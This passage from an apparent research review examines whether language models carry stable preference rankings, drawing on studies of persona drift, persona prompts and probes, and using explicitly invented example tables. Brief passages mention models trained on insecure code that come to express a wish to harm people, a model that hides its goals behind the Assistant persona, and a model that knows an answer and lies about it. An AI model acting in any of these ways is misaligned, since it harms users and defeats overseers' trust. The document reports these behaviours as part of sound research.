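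The inserted answer affected later answers in every model. Armstrong traced most of the effect to a single direction, shared across topics, in each model's internal activations. Removing this direction left at most 17% of the effect. In the instruction-tuned models, removing a random direction left at least 75%.

This suggests that the models carry forward a general record of having answered yes or no, rather than a separate ranking for each topic. But they don't simply copy the earlier answer. In three instruction-tuned models that Armstrong compared with their base versions, moving the activations towards "yes" made a later "yes" less likely for 14% to 49% of questions. In another model, changing the system prompt reversed how it used the record. The experiment doesn't show whether an answer affects unrelated subjects, because both questions always concerned the same subject.

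### Branching from one history

To separate the three explanations, a researcher can start with a short neutral conversation, ask for a choice from {a, b}, and then make copies that differ only in that exchange:

- Some copies keep the answer the model gave.
- Some contain an unrelated exchange of about the same length instead.
- Some show the other hotel as the model's answer.

The researcher then asks each copy one new question and discards the copy, so that the answer to one test question cannot influence another. If the model's reasoning stays in the context, the researcher should also compare copies with and without that reasoning.

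The copies with an unrelated exchange matter because a question may get a different answer just because it comes later. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (2026) compared asking models to name a brand with asking them to pick one in a second turn. The consensus brand differed between the two methods in 64% of product categories, compared with 1% between two halves of data collected in the same way. The change of wording may explain part of the difference between methods.

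When no hidden reasoning is involved, inserting an answer leads to the same probabilities for the next answer as waiting for the model to give it, because the text is identical. A researcher with access to these probabilities can calculate the probability of each full sequence of answers without sampling, by multiplying the probability of each answer given the earlier ones. It also helps to check how much probability falls on the offered options, a condition that *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) calls menu completeness, because a model that would usually refuse to choose reveals little about its ranking.

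#### An invented example

Adding a mountain campsite, e, and a beach campsite, f, extends the two rankings to abcdef and badcfe. The table shows how often a model would choose the mountain campsite under each explanation. The figures are invented for illustration. They assume 10% response error, an 80% chance of copying where copying is possible, and a ski pass that indicates the mountain type as reliably as hotel a does.

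| Earlier choice in the conversation | One ranking with noise | Ranking selected by context | Copies the last label | Copies the word "mountain" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated, random labels | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Mountain hotel, same label as e | 50% | 82% | 80% | 80% |
| Mountain hotel, same label as f | 50% | 82% | 20% | 80% |
| Ski pass over surfing lesson, random labels | 50% | 82% | 50% | 50% |

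If the researcher always listed the mountain option first, only the second row would appear in the data, and three of the four columns would be almost indistinguishable. Randomising the labels reveals label copying, but word copying still looks like a ranking. The last row distinguishes the two because the ski pass implies the same type as the hotel without repeating its label or the word "mountain".

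A model that repeats its most recent choice can also appear to have a ranking. To test for this, the researcher can show three mountain choices followed by one beach choice. Under the two-type mixture, the model should still choose the mountain campsite 89% of the time. If it mainly repeats its most recent choice, it will usually choose the beach. If the context selects a fixed type, the order of the earlier choices should make no difference.

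#### When histories differ in strength

In practice, a ski pass will probably be weaker evidence than a hotel. The check is still possible because a history h can affect answers only through the weights it gives to the types:

P(x | h) = Σₖ wₖ(h) pₖ(x),

where wₖ(h) is the weight on type k after that history, and pₖ(x) is how often type k chooses x.

Suppose the model picks the mountain campsite 82% of the time after the hotel choice and 66% after the ski pass. With two types and 10% error, the weights on the mountain type are 90% and 70%. Suppose also that, given a train and a coach, the mountain type takes the train 90% of the time and the beach type 50%. The model should then take the train 86% of the time after the hotel choice, 78% after the ski pass, and 70% after an unrelated exchange, which gives the types equal weight.

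| History | Mountain campsite | Train |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated exchange | 50% | 70% |
| Ski pass | 66% | 78% |
| Mountain hotel | 82% | 86% |

These three points lie on a straight line. If the train won only 60% of the time after the ski pass, the two histories would not have selected the same pair of types, even though both made the mountain campsite more popular. The decisive check is that different histories implying the same mixture of types must lead to the same predictions on every new question.

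The researcher needs at least three histories, since any two points lie on a line. A model with a single taste for mountains that grows stronger or weaker with the context would usually produce a curve, but a curve can look straight over a narrow range. Histories that strongly imply one type or the other are therefore the most useful. More samples from the same branch reduce only sampling error, so the researcher also needs many different histories and questions.

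### Order effects and forced choices

The order of the options can create false preference types. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) compared how 30 models chose between short-term and long-term rewards. For some models and time horizons, fewer than half of the choices stayed the same when the two options swapped places.

Mazeika and colleagues argue that models often express indifference by choosing according to position. When GPT-4o chose between $3,000 and a car, it picked whichever was listed as option A. When the amount was $10,000, it chose the money in both orders, and when the amount was $1,000, it chose the car in both. Averaging over the two orders turns "always A" into a 50% preference for each outcome, which made the fitted utilities more accurate.

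Averaging choices over both orders of the options can make a model that always picks the option labelled A look like a mixture of two equally common types with opposite preferences. Recording the order used in each question avoids this mistake, because a real type should predict the same choice in both orders.

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) show in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the answer format can change a model's answers considerably. They gave five models 180 survey questions with response scales, and either reversed the order of the responses or changed whether the model answered with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the average answer by more than 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was the standard deviation between the averages for people in 15 countries. In another test, the models compared cover letters written to express different cultural values.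 Requiring a reason before the rating shifted the ratings more than any other change in that test.

Khan and colleagues also retested Mazeika and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o values lives differently depending on the country. On a four-point scale with no neutral answer, GPT-4o again favoured some countries. When the researchers added a "no preference" option, it chose that option for every pair. They conclude that the original preferences were largely a product of the forced choice. Training may instead have taught the model to say that all lives are equal, even though it still favours some countries when it has to choose. Either way, a ranking found only in forced choices may not apply when the model can decline to choose, so some branches should include a neutral option.

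### How conversations change answers

There is good evidence that context can change a model's choices, although the studies below did not test for preference types. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) asked Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct to compare countries in five settings, including a news article, a school and a video blog. Rewording the questions changed the choices significantly in 3 of 30 tests. With the new wording held fixed, 31 of 60 tests comparing the settings were significant, while chance alone would produce about three. The model may have used different rankings in different settings, or it may have used the same rankings in different proportions.

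The content of the context seems to matter more than its length. Mazeika and colleagues put their questions after increasingly long extracts from software engineering tasks, which were unrelated to the preferences being measured, and found that the fitted utilities hardly changed. *Old Habits Die Hard* (2026) looked at questions that came up more than once in 100 conversations with a Llama 3.1 model. Some received different answers in different places, generally more often in conversations that stayed on one topic.

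In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared relevant and irrelevant questions. They replayed pre-written conversations to Gemma 3 27B as if the model had taken part in them. In one, the model's scripted replies contained increasingly strange claims about chakras, which some spiritual traditions regard as energy centres in the body.

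| Questions | Correct in an empty context | Correct after the related conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Chakras | 77.8% | 0% |
| The model's own consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% |
| General facts, after either conversation | 99.0% | 95.0% |

The researchers also measured the model's internal activations. They trained a classifier on general questions to find a direction that separated true answers from false ones. After the conversations, true and false answers to related questions had swapped sides along this direction, while answers to general questions stayed roughly where they were. Replayed conversations and one that Gemma produced itself had similar effects, which supports using inserted histories in a branching experiment.

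When the replayed text was a debate between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the activations switched back and forth with each speaker. After the model had written a science-fiction story about a conscious language model, the activations changed much less than after the conversations. Lampinen and colleagues think the model was playing whatever role the conversation suggested, without changing its underlying beliefs. In the debate, the most recent role apparently outweighed the earlier ones, so the conversation did not select one lasting type. However, these were questions of fact, and nobody has shown that a ranking of options would change in the same way.

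#### Persona drift

Developers train language models to answer as a helpful Assistant, but a long conversation can move a model away from this character. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) call this persona drift and measure it in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They instructed each model to play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a poet or a ghost, and recorded its activations while it answered 240 questions. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the default Assistant, and named the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A model's position along this axis indicates how Assistant-like its current character is.

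Coding and practical questions kept the models near the Assistant end. Conversations with emotionally vulnerable users or about the model's own nature tended to move them away from it. Lu and colleagues found that models further from the Assistant end were more likely to give harmful or bizarre replies. Keeping the activations within their normal range reduced these replies without making the models less capable.

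Drift along this axis is a change in character, but a model could drift far and still choose a over b, or reverse its choices while still sounding like the Assistant. To test whether character and ranking change together, a researcher could branch the conversation at several points, ask the model to choose between the same pairs each time, and compare its choices with its position on the axis. Capping the activations in half of the branches would then show whether the drift caused any change in the ranking.

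## Testing whether a persona prompt brings back the same ranking

A persona prompt can move a language model away from its usual character in one step, while a long conversation can do so gradually. Suppose a model's ordinary answers about hotels come partly from a mountain lover's ranking and partly from a beach lover's. If told to answer as a ski instructor, the model will probably choose a mountain hotel. It may be using the mountain lover's ranking that already shaped some of its ordinary answers, or it may have worked out a new ranking from the words "ski instructor".

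### The steps of the test

The researcher first collects choices without a persona prompt (default choices) and fits a mixture of rankings to them. The researcher must finalize the number of components before anyone looks at the persona data.

The test may end here, because a single ranking sometimes explains the default choices well enough. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted one ranking for each of seven models on each of four subjects (religions, animals, countries and policies). These rankings predicted 94.4% of held-out choices on average. If that figure counts single answers, a second ranking that disagreed with the main one on half of the pairs could produce at most about 11% of the answers. If it counts the most frequent answer to each pair, a second ranking could produce more of the answers than that and still go unnoticed. For some other models, Chawla and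 colleagues found that a mixture predicted better than a single set of values.

If the default choices need several components, the researcher gives the model a set of persona prompts and fits one ranking under each. For example, with rankings that all cover the same 100 hotels, the researcher uses 50 hotels to find the default component closest to each persona and the other 50 to measure how close it is, because using the same hotels for both would exaggerate the match.

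The table shows what a good match might look like, using invented rank correlations on the 50 held-out hotels. A correlation of 1 means the same order, and 0 means no relation.

| Persona prompt | Mountain component | Beach component |
|---|---|---|
| Ski instructor, first wording | 0.78 | 0.02 |
| Ski instructor, second wording | 0.74 | −0.05 |
| Ski instructor, third wording | 0.80 | 0.04 |
| Tax accountant | 0.52 | 0.49 |
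| Chess player | 0.47 | 0.51 |

The accountant and chess player personas are controls because neither has any obvious connection with mountains or beaches. Their rankings still correlate with each component at about 0.5, because almost everyone prefers a good hotel to a bad one. The ski instructor's correlation of 0.78 should therefore be compared with 0.5 rather than with zero.

Comparing the rankings from the three wordings shows whether the prompt produces a definite ranking. If they agreed with each other no better than with the accountant's, there would be no ranking to match. The researcher should also vary the order of the questions. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* tested 25 open-source models with more than two million responses and found that reordering the questions alone could cause large shifts in personality scores.

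### When a match is trivial

If a mixture gives every ranking a positive share, we learn nothing about the model by finding a persona's ranking in it. Even a single utility with logit noise produces such a mixture. For example, if a model values hotels a, b, c and d at 3, 2, 1 and 0, the logit gives the ranking dcba a share of about 0.08%. If the model is then told to look for the worst hotel and produces dcba, that ranking was already in the default mixture, but so were the other 23 possible rankings.

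Limiting the mixture to a few components helps, but some matches will still occur by chance, especially when there are few hotels. With four hotels and five different components, a random ranking has a 21% chance of being identical to one of them. With ten hotels, the best of five unrelated components will correlate with a persona's ranking at about 0.4 on average, and with 50 hotels at about 0.17. Choosing the best component on one set of hotels and measuring its match on another removes the advantage of picking the best of five.

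Fishburn's example poses a more serious problem, because its choice frequencies fit any share of abcd from 0% to 50%. If the ski instructor's ranking is abcd, an analyst who fitted the mixture of abcd and badc will find a perfect match, while one who fitted abdc and bacd will find none. The researcher should therefore calculate the smallest share the persona's ranking could have in any mixture that fits. In this example that share is zero, so the default frequencies provide no evidence that the model was using this ranking.

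To tell which mixture is right, a researcher needs several default choices from the same conversation. No published mixture appears to be based on such choices. The persona's answers are not enough, because they show only which tastes go together in that persona. If the ski instructor picks a over b and c over d, the default answers may still pair a with d and b with c.

### Creating a ranking or finding one

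Even a close match on held-out hotels may only show that the model can follow a description. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) uses persona prompts to induce preferences. Its 24 prompts combine different weights on the model's own payoff, other people's payoffs, inequality and the environment, and a control condition has no persona. Researchers can compare the intended weights with those inferred from the model's choices. One prompt tells the model to improve its own material outcome while favouring greater inequality. A model that does so shows it can act on an unusual preference when asked, but it may never have favoured inequality before.

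A prompt can also activate a preference that it does not describe. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how Berglund and colleagues trained a language model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. The training included no examples of Pangolin doing so. When the researchers later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German. The model had learned the preference before it saw the prompt, but the preference may not have influenced its ordinary answers.

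The ranking seen under a persona prompt can be new to the model, belong to a character the model has learned about but does not normally play, or already determine some of the model's default choices. The prompt brings back a preference type from the default mixture only in the last case.

To look for this, the researcher can test whether the default component predicts anything about the persona's ranking that the description does not. This involves giving the ski-instructor prompt to people, or to an unrelated language model, and asking them to guess the ranking. Suppose the component and the persona's ranking have a correlation of 0.78, and each has a correlation of 0.88 with the guess. After controlling for the guess, the correlation between them is only about 0.02, so the description explains the match. If each had a correlation of only 0.70 with the guess, 0.57 would remain. The component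 and the persona would then share some preferences that outsiders don't expect of a ski instructor, such as a dislike of hotels with a spa. The control personas must lack these preferences, because preferences that appear under every prompt may simply be habits of the model.

### What a persona might be

Marks, Lindsey and Olah of the AI company Anthropic offer a general account of personas called the persona selection model. Developers first train a language model to predict text from many sources. To predict a novel or an online argument well, the model has to represent what the people in it believe and want, so it learns to simulate many different characters. Further training refines one of them, the Assistant. According to this account, the Assistant's traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

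The account explains some otherwise puzzling results. When researchers train a model to write insecure code, it may also start to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues suggest that the training examples are evidence about the Assistant's character, since someone who secretly plants security holes is more likely to be malicious in other ways. The examples no longer have this effect if the instructions explicitly ask for insecure code. Measurements of the models' activations also support the account. For instance, the Assistant Axis that Lu and colleagues found already exists before the training that produces the Assistant.

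If the account is right, many persona prompts select characters that the model could already simulate. But those characters need not contribute to the model's default choices. If the Assistant gives nearly all the default answers, we should expect a single main ranking, with other rankings appearing only in contexts that elicit them.

A stronger version of the account does allow for a default mixture. It treats further training as Bayesian updating, where each training example raises or lowers the probability that a given character is the source of the Assistant's answers. If several characters remain probable, the Assistant could answer as different characters in different conversations. Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong for the evidence, partly because further training also creates some internal features that the original model lacks.

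#### Rival views

People disagree about whether the underlying model has goals of its own, apart from the Assistant's. On the "shoggoth" view, named after a fictional monster, it does, and the Assistant is only a mask. Traces of the same ranking might then appear under every persona, although a model that hid its goals well might leave none in its ordinary choices. On the "operating system" view, the model is a neutral simulator and all goals belong to the characters it simulates. Personas could then share the machinery for comparing options without sharing any preferences.

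The "router" view lies between these. It holds that the model has a simple mechanism for choosing which persona to use, and that this mechanism could serve a goal that none of the personas has. Marks and colleagues imagine a model trained to answer knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model might always play Alice, who knows what happened and lies about it, or it might play Alice most of the time and switch to Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020, whenever the Olympics come up. Its answers would be the same either way. Similarly, switching between two ordinary rankings could produce what looks like one odd ranking.

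The Assistant could also be a part played by another character, or only one character in a story the model is following. In a story about corruption, a helpful Assistant could later become harmful without having planned to. A persona's ranking would then depend on the plot as well as the persona prompt, so an early match between rankings might not last.

#### A coin that favours the Assistant

Marks and colleagues tested whether the Assistant's preferences appear in text the Assistant is not supposed to be writing. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user who was about to flip a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a probability question, one of the tasks Claude most prefers, and tails meant a harmful request, one of those it least prefers. The message broke off just before the result, and Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the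 time.

The researchers repeated this with each pairing of five preferred and five disliked tasks, then swapped heads and tails, for 50 versions in total. Claude generally gave the preferred outcome a much higher probability, whereas its base model typically gave each outcome about 50%.

So a preference can recur without a persona prompt, and even in someone else's part of the dialogue. But the experiment compared only the top and bottom of Claude's ranking, so it doesn't show that the order of the tasks in between recurs. The result also fits several of the rival views. The underlying model may have adopted the Assistant's preferences, it may predict that events will turn out as the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may leak into other text. If they also leak into other personas, those personas' rankings will all resemble the default ranking to some extent, which is another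 reason to include unrelated controls.

### Seven characters and 6,000 tasks

*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, by Gilg, Beckmann, Paleka and Butlin, is the most detailed study of rankings under different personas. They offered Gemma 3 27B two tasks at a time and let it choose which to complete. The 6,000 tasks came from real conversations with ChatGPT, collections of instructions, competition mathematics, and harmful or ethically difficult requests. They used the same method as Mazeika and colleagues to fit separate utilities for the default Assistant and six prompted personas: a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an evil character, and Aura, an AI that believes it has subjective experiences.

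The utilities of different personas were only weakly or moderately correlated. The highest correlation was 0.51, between the mathematician and the strategist, and the lowest was −0.27, between the slacker and the evil persona. The correlations were low partly because Gilg and colleagues chose the personas to be different. They first tried 15 persona prompts on 500 tasks, grouped those with similar results, and took one from each group. The low correlations therefore don't show that personas in general have little in common.

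With the prompt "You are a helpful assistant", the model's utilities on a sample of 200 tasks had a correlation of 0.975 with its utilities without any persona prompt. This comes close to a successful recurrence test, because describing the default character brought back nearly the same utilities. It also shows how high a correlation the method can produce when two conditions share a ranking.

None of the other personas comes near this figure, but one of them could still match a minority component of the default choices. Suppose 90% of a model's default answers about hotels come from the ranking abcd and 10% from dcba. A single utility fitted to all the answers will put the hotels in the order abcd. A persona with the ranking dcba will look like the exact opposite of the default, although its ranking produces one default answer in ten. Gilg and colleagues did not fit a mixture to the default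 choices, so we can't tell from their correlations whether such a component exists.

The prompts also describe the preferences in some detail. The mathematician's, for example, includes a love of proofs and a dislike of creative writing, so even a close match could come from the description alone.

#### Predicting one persona's choices with another's probe

The main question in the study was whether personas share the machinery for evaluating tasks. To find out, Gilg and colleagues trained a linear probe, which predicts the utility of a task from a weighted sum of the model's activations:

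û = w · x + b.

Here x is the list of activations at the end of the user's message, and w and b are numbers the researchers estimate. They fitted the probe to 4,000 tasks for the default Assistant. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the Assistant's utilities at about 0.87.

They then kept w and b fixed and applied the probe to the model's activations under the other persona prompts. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's, so a probe that only predicted what the Assistant would like should have scored about −0.146. The actual probe's predictions had a correlation of +0.243 with the evil persona's utilities. The researchers also trained a probe on each of the seven characters and tested it on the other six. In all 42 cases, the probe predicted better than the similarity of the two characters' utilities would suggest.

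A correlation of 0.243 is still weak, since it corresponds to only about 6% of the variance. With the total number of training tasks held at 2,000, training on four personas instead of one raised the average correlation for a persona left out of training from 0.49 to 0.71.

The probe's direction also seems to affect choices between two tasks. When the researchers added this direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other, the model chose the task with the added direction about 95% of the time, averaged across the six personas. Reversing the signs reduced this to about 5%. The same intervention had almost no effect on Qwen 3.5 122B, the larger model in the study, although a probe predicted that model's utilities even more accurately.

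#### Why a shared probe is not a shared ranking

A probe can work for two personas whose rankings have nothing in common. Suppose one number in the activations represents how well a hotel suits the character the model is playing. When the model plays a ski instructor, this number is +1 for the mountain hotel and −1 for the beach hotel. When it plays a surfer, the signs are reversed. A probe that reads this number will predict both characters' choices perfectly.

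In the equation, w stays the same while x changes with the prompt. Even a small change to the prompt can change a task's score. In another test, Gilg and colleagues changed one sentence of a ten-sentence biography, for instance from being fascinated by talks about AI to finding them dull. In 36 of 40 such comparisons on Gemma, the score of the task related to that sentence changed more than the scores of the other 49 tasks.

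The probe's success with the evil persona is therefore evidence that the model compares options in partly the same way under different prompts. It is not evidence that the evil persona's ranking was present in the default choices. A ranking recurs only if the options stay in the same order, and this result is interesting because their order changed.

#### Looking for a ranking under all the personas

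Gilg and colleagues also looked for the hidden common ranking that one might expect on the shoggoth view. If this ranking resembled the Assistant's preferences, every probe's errors should lean towards the Assistant.

They found that the probe's errors mainly resembled the utilities of the persona it was trained on. After controlling for the tested persona's preferences, the predictions still had an average correlation of 0.67 with the training persona's utilities and 0.29 with the Assistant's. When they also controlled for the training persona's preferences, the remaining errors resembled the Assistant's utilities about as much as Aura's and the strategist's, and slightly less than the mathematician's. This is evidence against a common ranking close to the Assistant's. The test could have missed a common ranking that is unlike any of the seven characters' rankings, or one that a linear probe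 can't detect.

#### Personas produced by further training

The sharing was much weaker when the persona came from further training. Gilg and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 122B to behave like a sadist. The Assistant's probe predicted the sadist's utilities with a correlation of −0.10, and the sadist's probe predicted the Assistant's with a correlation of 0.05. Each probe predicted its own character's utilities well, with correlations of 0.94 for the Assistant and 0.71 for the sadist.

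It isn't clear whether the training or the model accounts for the difference. In Llama 3.1 8B, a probe fitted to the original model did predict the preferences of all 11 specially trained characters better than expected from the similarity of their utilities. Gilg and colleagues mention that a small model may have to use the same machinery for several personas, while a larger one has room to keep them separate. If so, results from Gemma may not apply to the largest current models.

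### Do personas keep their own rankings?

A persona can match a default component only if it has a stable ranking. In *Stick to your Role!*, Kovač, Portelas and colleagues (2024) tested how stable personas' values are in 21 language models, all of them now old. They told each model to play one of 60 characters from Tolkien's fiction or one of 50 real people. The model then talked briefly about grammar, a joke, a poem, history or chess with another copy of itself, which played a human user. Finally, the model answered a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure ten personal values, such as benevolence, tradition and power. They asked each question in a separate copy of the conversation.

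They measured stability in two ways. Ipsative stability is the correlation between one character's ranking of values after one conversation and its ranking after another. Rank-order stability is the correlation between how the characters rank on a given value, such as benevolence, after one conversation and how they rank on it after another.

Invented scores for two characters show why both measures are necessary.

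| Character and conversation | Benevolence | Tradition | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf, after a joke | 5.5 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Saruman, after a joke | 5.0 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| Gandalf, after chess | 5.0 | 4.3 | 2.6 |
| Saruman, after chess | 5.4 | 4.1 | 2.1 |

Both characters, a wizard who resists power and one who seeks it, always put benevolence first and power last, so their ipsative stability is perfect. But they swap places with each other on every value, so their rank-order stability is as low as possible. The model has one stable ranking of values and uses it for both characters.

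Kovač and colleagues found that the most stable model, Mixtral-8x7B-Instruct, reached an ipsative stability of 0.84 without a persona. When it played personas, its rank-order stability was 0.43 for fictional characters and 0.50 for real people. In longer conversations with the fictional characters, rank-order stability fell from 0.42 after three messages to about 0.16 after 43, while ipsative stability hardly changed. They conclude that the characters drifted towards a similar set of values.

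The characters' values also predicted their choices poorly. In one task, the characters decided how many coins to give a beggar. More benevolent characters tended to give more, but the correlation was below 0.3 even for Mixtral.

#### Newer models

The same research group, Flowers Team, now maintains a public *Stick To Your Role! Leaderboard* that includes models from 2025. The highest rank-order stability on it is 0.813, for Qwen2.5-VL-72B, followed by Llama 3.3 70B at 0.810 and QwQ-32B at 0.809. These figures are not directly comparable with those from 2024 because the leaderboard uses a new set of characters and longer texts, and usually gives each character a different topic. However, Mixtral scores only 0.281 on the leaderboard, so the best newer models are more stable than Mixtral under the same conditions. Some newer models are less stable, such as Phi-4, which scores 0.099.

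High rank-order stability means that a model's characters differ from one another in the same way across conversations. That makes a recurrence test possible, but it doesn't show that any of the characters appears in the default answers.

*Stable Personas* (2026) reports even more consistent results for a single trait. Models played people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms in separate conversations, 50 times for each condition. The persona prompt accounted for 92.3% of the variance in the models' self-descriptions and 89.5% in observers' ratings. Differences between conversations under identical conditions accounted for only about 7%.

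Such percentages depend on how different the personas are. If scores vary between identical conversations with a standard deviation of 2, and the averages for the different prompts have a standard deviation of 7, the prompts explain 49/(49 + 4), or 92%, of the variance. If the personas are more similar and their averages have a standard deviation of only 2, the prompts explain 50% with the same noise. Prompts for low and high levels of a trait are easy to tell apart, but two personas that differ only on hotels c and d would be much harder to distinguish.
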